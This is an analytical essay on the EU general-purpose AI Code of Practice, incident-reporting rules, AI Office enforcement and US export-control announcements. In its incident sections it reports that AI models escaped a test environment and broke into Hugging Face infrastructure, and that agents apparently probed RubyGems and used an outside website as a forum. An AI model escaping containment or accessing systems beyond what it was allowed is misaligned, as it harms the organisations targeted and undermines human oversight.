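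Unlike Article 55, the code exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. A court might accept that very little protection is "adequate" for such a model under Article 55, but the code's drafters treated the point as settled. The exemption will cover more models as the downloadable ones improve.

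### Reporting a serious incident

The code makes the biggest change to the duty to report incidents. "Without undue delay" could mean an hour or a month, depending on the circumstances. The code adds four deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model | 5 days |
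| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report describes what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company is responding. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

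Suppose a company learns on 1 September that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital's network, but hasn't disrupted the hospital's operations or hurt anyone. The company's first report is due by 6 September and an update by 4 October. If it resolves the incident on 20 October, its final report is due by 19 December.

Three of the four deadlines match those in Article 73 of the Act, which binds providers of high-risk systems. The code extends them to general-purpose models, for which the Act sets no number of days. The fourth deadline, five days, is for cybersecurity breaches, a category the code adds. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. It does not mention cyberattacks, so under the Act alone, someone has to argue that a hack caused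 one of those harms for it to count.

A fixed deadline can also weaken a duty. If the company knows within an hour that its agent is attacking a hospital, waiting until the fifth day could well be an undue delay. The code keeps the phrase "without undue delay" alongside its deadlines, so they are best read as outer limits, but a busy compliance team may still treat the fifth day as the due date.

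Few other official texts explain the Article 55 duty. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers Article 73 but not Article 55. The Commission also published a reporting form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the code's commitment on incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A company that used the form would therefore report under the Act in the code's terms, even if it had refused to sign the code.

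Summaries have added deadlines of their own. *The EU AI Act and what it means for managing incidents* (Evans), an online digest of a vendor's blog post, gives 72 hours as the Act's deadline for reporting serious incidents. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 contains that figure, though the GDPR has a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the code's deadlines correctly but writes that signatories "are required" to meet them. Signatories have only promised to do so and can withdraw their signatures at any time.

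#### Hugging Face and RubyGems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

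OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, which involved the online software registry RubyGems. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. The company also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv infers in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI may be reading the phrase "serious incident" rather narrowly.

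The code is much more precise about when to report than about what to report. Signatories have five days to report a "serious" cybersecurity breach, but the company makes the first judgment about whether a breach is serious. Signatories also consider near misses, events that could have become serious incidents, when they reassess a model's risks, but these do not trigger an incident report. If the agents at RubyGems tried to exploit a flaw and failed, OpenAI could argue that even a signatory had nothing to report.

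The code does not provide for an independent investigation either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that the EU does not require one, and that the public learned of recent incidents mainly from outside researchers, government evaluators and the companies themselves. California also has a reporting duty, but officials there said the Hugging Face hack did not meet its threshold.

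### Which risks a company must assess

Critics of the code have objected most to its list of risks. Article 55 covers "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. No company can test for everything in that definition, so the code's drafters had to decide which risks every signatory would examine.

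The code's first draft, of November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept large-scale illegal discrimination on the main list. In March 2025, the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved it to a separate list of further risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the code was weakening it.

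The final code has a main list of four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories treat these four as systemic risks without further analysis and define measurable risk levels for each. They also list other possible risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, threats to privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power, and then decide which of these are systemic. A company has to consider discrimination, but it may conclude that this is not a systemic risk of its model and take no further steps.

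Such a company could reasonably argue that discrimination is not a systemic risk, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models also discriminate. But the legislators mentioned harmful bias and discrimination when discussing systemic risks in recital 110. The final code is therefore about as broad as Article 55, but it lets the company make the first decision on everything outside the four main risks. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that the MEP Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final version, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

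The code's commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version. The drop is weak evidence that the code became less demanding, because the drafters merged and reorganised many of the commitments.

#### When a company can do without outside evaluators

Under one of two exceptions, signatories do not need an outside evaluation if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the model's risks.

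The other exception applies when the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that has been through the code's full risk assessment. It can also be one that never was assessed this way, as long as it was on the market before the code came out, the company knows it well, and the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The exception should matter less for the most advanced models, because the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from minor differences. A company's most capable model yet will seldom meet that condition.

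Both exceptions make the code weaker than a promise of outside evaluation for every model, but not weaker than Article 55, which doesn't require outside evaluation. A critic who compares the code with an earlier draft or with ideal practice can correctly call it diluted even though it still asks for more than the law.

### What signing the code does in law

Paragraph 2 of *Article 55* gives a provider three ways to show that it meets the duties:

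| What the provider follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| A harmonised European standard | A presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties |
| A code of practice | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
| Neither | The provider must show that it complies by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses |

Suppose the AI Office thinks a company tested its model too lightly for cyberattack risks. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on testing, it would be presumed to have complied with the law, and the AI Office would have to show that it hadn't. Following the code would give the company good evidence in its favour but no such presumption, so the AI Office could find the evidence insufficient. The drafters wrote in the code's opening objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence of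 compliance".

The practical difference between following the code and complying with the Act may be small. The Commission and the member states' AI Board assessed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, and it would be awkward for the AI Office to punish a company that had fully followed it. Signing also has one binding consequence, which is that Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

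Secondary summaries often describe the code as if it had the legal effect of a standard. A law firm's article on Mondaq says that signing should bring "a presumption of compliance" with the duties the code covers. A copy of the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that regulators "will assume" that companies following the code meet the legal requirements. A company that believed either claim might stop checking whether its safety measures work, because it would expect the AI Office to have to prove non-compliance.

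The code's own wording could add to the confusion. Its measure on who is responsible for risk inside a company "is presumed to be fulfilled" if the company follows a particular management structure. That presumption covers only whether the signatory has met this measure of the code, not whether it has complied with Article 55.

### The good-faith promise

Companies had little time to put the code into practice before the duties applied, so the European Commission offered signatories some leeway in two sets of questions and answers. In its Q&A on the code, it wrote that if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would not consider them to have broken the code and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its General FAQ, it wrote only that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" them to have broken the code, and made no promise about the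 Act. Under both texts, the AI Office would treat such companies as acting in good faith and help them comply.

The Q&A could not suspend the regulation. From 2 August 2025, Article 55 applied to every provider that put a new model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it had signed the code. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

The promise probably had less effect than it seems, because the Act itself delayed enforcement. The Commission could not investigate or fine these providers until 2 August 2026, so for the first year non-signatories were in no more danger of a fine than signatories. In the decision model above, the chance of a Commission inquiry, p, and the fine, f, were both already zero.

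The promise did tell companies what the regulator expected of them. But if a safety manager asked for money for better security and cited the legal duty in force since August, a colleague who wanted to wait could now answer with an official statement that partial compliance was acceptable for the time being. The Commission also tied its leniency to signing a voluntary text, so a company that met half its duties in its own way received no such assurance.

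The Commission defended this promise on the grounds that some measures, such as cybersecurity, take time and that signatories are more open about what they do. The promise also had an end date, unlike an agency's announcement that it will not enforce a rule. The Commission said it would enforce full compliance, with fines, from 2 August 2026. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many signatories used the extra time, so its effect on safety is unknown.

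Law firms made the promise look more valuable than it was. William Fry told clients in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories are "shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year" and that non-signatories have no such protection. It did not mention that the Commission could not yet fine anyone. It also dated the end of the grace period to 2 August 2025, a year too early. The law firm Paul, Weiss was more careful and put a question mark after "Potential safe harbour" (a safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions).

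### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require companies to correct problems. The Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

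Mätzler's wording about the three chapters may not be the AI Office's own. If it describes the Office's approach accurately, it shows how far the code has replaced the law as the test of compliance. A company that has not signed the code must still comply with the Act, which does not require it to comply with the code's chapters by any route.

The Commission's own description of how it treats the two groups supports his reading:

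- For signatories, it concentrates on whether they follow the code.
- Non-signatories have to report what they have done and explain how it meets the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about them.

Both signatories and non-signatories can end up measuring themselves against the code. A non-signatory may depart from it but has to explain each departure, which takes time and may invite more questions.

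Henna Virkkunen described the Commission's safety questions to AI companies in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. The code covers outside evaluation, but the AI Act's article on safety duties does not mention it. Virkkunen said that some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

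In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the further details the Commission wanted in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

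*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty may be that the Hugging Face hack began in an internal test, while the Act mostly regulates models that a company has put on the market. The code avoids this problem for signatories, who commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. If a court later held that Article 55 did not extend that far, the AI Office would have received information through the code that the law did not entitle it to.

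### A study that reads the code like a statute

On 28 October 2026 the EU published a study of a single part of the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concerns Commitment 8, under which signatories decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. A signatory can meet the main measure by dividing the work among four groups:

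1. A board committee oversees how the company manages risk.
2. The executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development.
4. An audit function checks whether the arrangements work and reports to the board.

The study sets out how to interpret this commitment and what companies should do first. It interprets the commitment as lawyers interpret legislation, by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, under which judges prefer a reading that gives a provision practical effect. It then turns the result into a detailed checklist.

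Article 55 only obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and does not mention boards, risk officers or auditors. The drafters of the voluntary code concluded that companies need clear responsibilities to manage these risks well. The study interprets that code, which is itself an interpretation of the law, and a manager who works through the checklist is following a condensed version of the study.

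There is a good case for such a study, because signatories have made a promise in fairly general words and the AI Office will check whether they keep it, so both need to know what the words mean. Lawyers also interpret contracts closely without confusing them with statutes. But according to the study's abstract, Measure 8.1 "requires providers" to allocate responsibilities, when it applies only to providers that have signed the code. Readers who first learn of the code this way could easily mistake it for law.

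Others had already started to read the code this way. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a document on the contents of a company's safety framework and marked the parts it had derived from the code or the Act. In one note, it interpreted the wording of a "requirement" in Measure 1.1.

### Does the code weaken or strengthen the Act?

The Commission writes in its Q&A that the code imposes no obligations and does not extend existing ones. But when Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the scope of the Act.

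The Commission is right that the code is voluntary, since a company can decline to sign and comply in another way. Meta has a point that the code goes beyond the Act, because its five-day deadline and its promise to hire outside evaluators do not appear in Article 55. If the AI Office expects non-signatories to explain how their measures differ from the code, these additions will affect them too.

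Most other large developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. This suggests that companies with very different views of regulation found the safety commitments acceptable. The companies may also have already been doing much of what the code contains.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and described it as a minimum standard of practice. On this view, the code strengthens the Act by giving the AI Office something specific to check. The office can establish that a company missed a five-day deadline much more easily than that it delayed unduly.

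People who want stricter safety rules worry mainly that companies decide too much for themselves. Under the code, each company defines its own risk levels, explains why a given level is acceptable and judges whether its model has reached it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that providers partly control. She would not dictate providers' choices, but wants a public taxonomy that makes them visible, including the choice of when to stop testing.

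The code's glossary shows how this could become the legal endogeneity that Edelman described. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time. If the leading companies all tested less, the standard for best practice would fall too. The drafters partly guarded against this by often holding signatories to the "state of the art", which they defined as going beyond best practice. But a handful of companies do much of the research that sets the state of the art, so they would still strongly influence their own standard.

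Several safety organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accept the code. In an open letter of November 2026 that Uuk summarises, they ask EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the code in full, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Those checks would take staff, and the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the Commission's powers began in August, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

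## Rules suspended or postponed by announcement

An announcement can stop a rule from operating, whereas guidelines and codes fill in the details of a rule that remains in operation. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told companies in a press release that it would not enforce a binding rule on AI exports. It took another 18 months to repeal the rule. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by amending the Act, but companies knew about the plan eight months before it became law.

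### A press release in place of a repeal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Until then, companies needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, including China. The rule extended this requirement to the whole world, with exceptions meant for destinations that BIS did not consider a security concern. It also introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain highly capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

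BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, or until January 2026 for some parts, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

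Two days before the May deadline, Commerce published a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It combined three statements:

- Commerce had "announced a rescission" of the rule.
- BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission", and would replace the rule at some later time.
- Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

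Only Kessler's instruction had any effect that day. To repeal a rule, an agency must publish another rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and BIS had not done so. The Diffusion Rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of binding federal rules.

The release also existed in two versions. According to the web page, dated 13 May, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, which sounds like a finished decision. A PDF dated 12 May and linked from that page used "initiated" instead. When GAO asked which was right, Commerce replied that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code until the process was complete.

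#### How lawyers reported it

Law firms wrote to their clients within days. Some described the legal position accurately even in their headlines, as in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Others announced a completed repeal in the headline and corrected it in the text. The first paragraph of Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) says that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, and the text of Wiley's alert, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, says that the formal notice was still to come.

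Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) was the least accurate summary. It told clients that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule, but BIS had put off the formal rescission. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) made a similar mistake, reporting that Commerce had announced it "has rescinded" the rule.

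Even the careful firms made the rule look less established than it was. Reed Smith and Baker McKenzie both said it was due to take effect on 15 May, but that was the compliance date, and the rule had been in effect since January. A reader would have concluded that Commerce had stopped the rule before it took effect, when Commerce had stopped enforcing a rule that was already law.

Baker McKenzie's lawyers wrote that the regulations "still remain unchanged", but that "for compliance purposes" the announcement appeared to restore the position before January. They added that the control on model weights had "effectively been removed". They had read the binding rule and knew it was still in force, but their advice substituted the announcement for it. That advice was realistic, because no other agency could enforce the rule.

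### The Government Accountability Office's decision

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent its announcement to Congress. GAO asked Commerce for its views and received them on 30 January 2026. It issued decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the press release.

The case depended on the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove the rule. If a disapproval becomes law, the rule has no force.

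The Act's definition of "rule" covers more than binding rules. It comes from the Administrative Procedure Act and includes any agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that is designed to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". Much ordinary guidance fits that definition, so GAO could find that a press release was a "rule" without finding that it had the legal force of a regulation.

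#### The planned rescission

GAO treated the press release as two separate actions, one of which was the planned rescission. Commerce argued that it had merely announced the start of a rulemaking to rescind the rule. GAO agreed that Congress had nothing to review yet, because GAO knew of no step Commerce had taken towards a repeal.

BIS had made one attempt at a formal rescission. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows official notices. In the government's published agenda, BIS had described the project as a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule's changes, which is less than the press release had suggested. The withdrawal left the Diffusion Rule in force, so it does not undermine GAO's conclusion.

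#### The promise not to enforce

On the non-enforcement policy, GAO ruled against Commerce. It went through the definition element by element:

1. The release was a statement by an agency. The export control law gives its powers to the President but directs that Commerce carry them out, and Commerce had used its own authority.
2. It applied generally, because it covered every company subject to the Diffusion Rule, and it concerned future conduct.
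3. It implemented a policy, since Commerce had decided not to use its enforcement powers and presented this as a break with the previous administration. It also described agency practice, because it reported an instruction to staff.

Commerce objected that its announcement was not a final action, citing *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 appeals court case in which an action counted as final only if it completed the agency's decision-making and had legal consequences. GAO replied that this test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not whether Congress can review a rule.

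GAO still used its earlier decisions to judge whether the policy was provisional. In 2024 it had held that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, because the institute was inviting comments and intended to revise the text. Commerce was not inviting comments on Kessler's instruction and could not name any further step that might change it. GAO therefore considered the policy final, even though the repeal was not yet final.

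#### The exception for internal procedure

The Congressional Review Act exempts rules about a particular company, rules on agency management or personnel, and rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO quickly dismissed the first two. Commerce had a better argument on the third, since an instruction to enforcement staff does concern how an agency works. It compared its policy to earlier changes in enforcement that GAO had exempted. GAO considered several precedents:

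| Earlier action | Did it have to go to Congress? | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department adopts "zero tolerance" for illegal entry (decided 2018) | No | Immigration law already made the conduct illegal |
| Homeland Security stops returning some migrants to Mexico to wait for proceedings (2023) | No | The same law still decided who could stay |
| Education Department suspends penalties for missed student loan payments for 12 months (2024) | No | Payments stayed due and interest kept accruing |
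| Federal Reserve sends supervisory letters to banks (2019 and 2020) | Yes | The letters shaped how banks ran themselves |
| Credit union regulator ends a duty to report certain fee income, in a press statement (January 2026) | Yes | It encouraged credit unions to change what they did |

The student loan case comes closest to supporting Commerce's position. Borrowers still owed the money, just as exporters were still subject to the Diffusion Rule, and in both cases the government withheld penalties. GAO answered that the Education Department had only postponed the date for assessing compliance, whereas Commerce had stopped assessing it altogether, for every company and with no end date.

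That distinction is reasonable, but GAO made it harder to follow by writing that Commerce had eliminated rights and obligations after saying that the rule remained legally in effect. Commerce had removed the practical reason to comply. GAO showed that this change was substantial partly by using Commerce's own statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that outsiders were barely affected.

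#### What happened next

Under the Act, the policy could not take effect until Commerce had submitted it. But GAO cannot give an agency orders, and BIS had neither submitted the press release nor said whether it would, according to an alert by the law firm Pillsbury. The Senate printed the decision in its record on 18 May 2026, as reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). In recent years it has accepted such a printing in place of the agency's own submission, which lets a senator propose disapproval.

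Congress could have disapproved the policy only with the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and the policy came from his own administration. The decision therefore clarified the law without changing what BIS did. It may matter more to other agencies, since they can no longer argue that a promise not to enforce a rule is too informal for Congress to review.

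### What exporters still risked

Suppose a company relied on the press release and shipped chips without a licence on 1 June 2025. Only the Diffusion Rule required a licence for the destination country, and no exception applied. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law, so the company remains exposed until June 2030, more than 16 months after the current presidential term ends. Kessler's instruction does not bind a later under secretary. In the decision model above, the press release lowered the chance of an inquiry to almost nothing, but only while the policy lasted.

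The company would have a good defence, because the regulator had publicly said it would not enforce the rule and, as Pillsbury noted, companies had arguably relied on that statement. Pillsbury nevertheless advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, although the May 2025 headlines had given nearly the opposite impression.

The risk could also pass to other companies. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item they know is connected to an export violation. A data centre that bought the unlicensed chips could therefore break the rules itself, even though it had exported nothing. Pillsbury mentioned this provision only as a possible complication, and BIS does not seem to have used it in this way.

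A promise not to enforce a rule is even less helpful to a company that wants to use an exception the rule created. The Diffusion Rule created new exceptions as well as new duties, and exporters could not tell from the press release whether they could still use the exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity since May 2025 about parts of the rule that had confirmed earlier BIS guidance. BIS eventually kept one of the exceptions, for manufacturing.

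#### A rule that BIS suspended formally

Commerce could have avoided most of this uncertainty by publishing a rule, as it did six months later when it suspended a different one. On 30 September 2025 BIS had expanded its restrictions on certain listed foreign companies to cover their affiliates. It then published a rule suspending this expansion for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). When the year was up, another published rule, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

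An exporter who checked the regulations during that time would have found that the duty was suspended, and until when. In the second suspension, BIS explained that the export control law lets it make such changes in a final rule without prior notice and comment. The same law applied in May 2025.

The difficulty of repealing the Diffusion Rule does not explain why Commerce did not publish a short suspension while it worked on the full repeal. Commerce could argue that repealing a rule this large takes more work than pausing a smaller one and might need White House review, but that would only explain why it could not publish the full repeal within days.

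### The formal rescission

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule published in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026 and effective the same day. In the summary, BIS writes that the new rule "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule", that the old rule "has never been enforced", and that the changes formalise the rescission it announced in May 2025.

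That summary is slightly too broad. Morrison Foerster found that BIS had removed most but not all of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the control on model weights and several exceptions, but kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of a provision that extends US controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology.

Only a small part of the new rule deals with the rescission, and most of it imposes new restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned.

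The 15 November press release for the new rule (BIS, 2026) describes only the measures on remote access and does not mention the Diffusion Rule or its rescission. Someone who read only the press release in May 2025 would have believed that the rule was gone when it was still law. In November 2026, such a reader would not have learned that BIS had repealed it, but this did little harm because nobody was enforcing the rule. It is more serious that the new release omits the licence requirement for the five countries, since a company that exports chips to Brazil could read the whole text and think that the new rule did not concern it.

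The law firm Wiley published "BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule" in 2025. Its later article, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reports that the new rule "formalizes the rescission". It describes the 2025 announcement, more accurately than the earlier headline did, as guidance that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

The same alert describes another informal statement, which companies had relied on for much longer. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that the export rules did not cover selling computing power over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The new rule narrows this position considerably, and data centres that already provide such services on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Morrison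 Foerster, BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Companies that followed the agency's published opinion may therefore have to argue that they complied with the law at the time.

### The Huawei chip guidance

In the same May 2025 press release, Commerce announced three pieces of guidance, one about Chinese AI chips. The press release made the law on those chips look stricter than the guidance did, and Commerce changed the release within days.

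At first Commerce wrote that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The press repeated this immediately, for instance in Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025). By the following week, The Japan Times reported, Commerce had replaced the sentence with a warning about "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs, including specific Huawei Ascend chips". (PRC is the People's Republic of China, and ICs are integrated circuits, or chips.) On 16 May, Akin added a note to its alert saying that BIS had published an updated release. The release's web page still has its original date of 13 May, so a reader today cannot see that anything changed.

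The document behind the announcement, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), is more cautious than the first press release. BIS reasons as follows:

1. Advanced Chinese chips are probably subject to US export rules, because their makers probably used American software or equipment.
2. Designing and producing such chips probably required a BIS licence at several stages, such as when the designer sent the files to the factory.
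3. Without a licence, the chips were probably made in violation of the rules.
4. Anyone who then uses, buys or finances such a chip, knowing this, risks violating General Prohibition 10.

BIS presumes that the prohibition applies to three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company can try to rebut that presumption by asking its supplier to confirm that the necessary licences existed. BIS also promises not to take action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse what it can do. The guidance therefore does not fit the claim that every use is a violation.

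BIS's May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips may have brought more buyers within General Prohibition 10 without amending it. The prohibition applies only to someone who has "knowledge" of a violation, which the export rules define to include awareness of a high probability. The guidance states that there is a "high probability" that a licence was required. Before it was published, a company that bought Ascend chips could plausibly say that it didn't know how Huawei made them, but a later buyer would find this much harder.

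China's commerce ministry said that the United States had adjusted its press release but that the guidance itself remained unchanged, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) and MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). The ministry objected to the whole policy, which it called discriminatory. It seems to have been right about the texts, because the correction only brought the press release closer to the guidance, which already referred to risk.

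Law firms kept using stronger language after the correction. On 19 May Crowell & Moring told clients that the named chips "are prohibited for all persons" to use or sell, and explained further down that the presumption could be overcome, though with difficulty. In July Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described the guidance as "effectively requiring a license for any use". Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* quoted the softened sentence about risks, then added the firm's own phrase "anywhere in the world".

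That addition is less of a mistake than it looks, because BIS addresses the guidance to companies "in the United States and abroad". The original press release was right about geography but wrong to present a probable violation as a certain one. The firms' strict summaries are also defensible as practical advice, since a company is unlikely to obtain reliable proof of a Chinese chip factory's licences.

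### The AI Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of the AI Omnibus. Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

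For eight months, companies had a binding date and an official proposal to change it. A Commission proposal has no legal force, and Parliament and the Council can amend it, reject it or take too long to adopt it. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council amended the proposal to make those the fixed start dates. A company that planned around the original proposal would have expected a movable start date that never became law.

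Relying on the proposal was riskier for duties that already applied, such as AI literacy. The Commission wanted to remove that duty, but the legislators only softened it. An employer that cancelled its training in November 2025, believing the requirement was being abolished, would have been in breach from then on and would still have a duty today.

#### Whether to wait

For the high-risk duties, a company could wait for a while without breaking any rule, because it did not yet have to comply. Its risk was that it would run out of time if the amendment failed. How long it could safely wait depended on how much preparation it needed:

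| Time needed to prepare | Latest starting date for 2 August 2026 | Stage of the Omnibus on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2 November 2025 | Not yet proposed |
| 6 months | 2 February 2026 | Proposed, with no agreement for another three months |
| 3 months | 2 May 2026 | Five days before the agreement |
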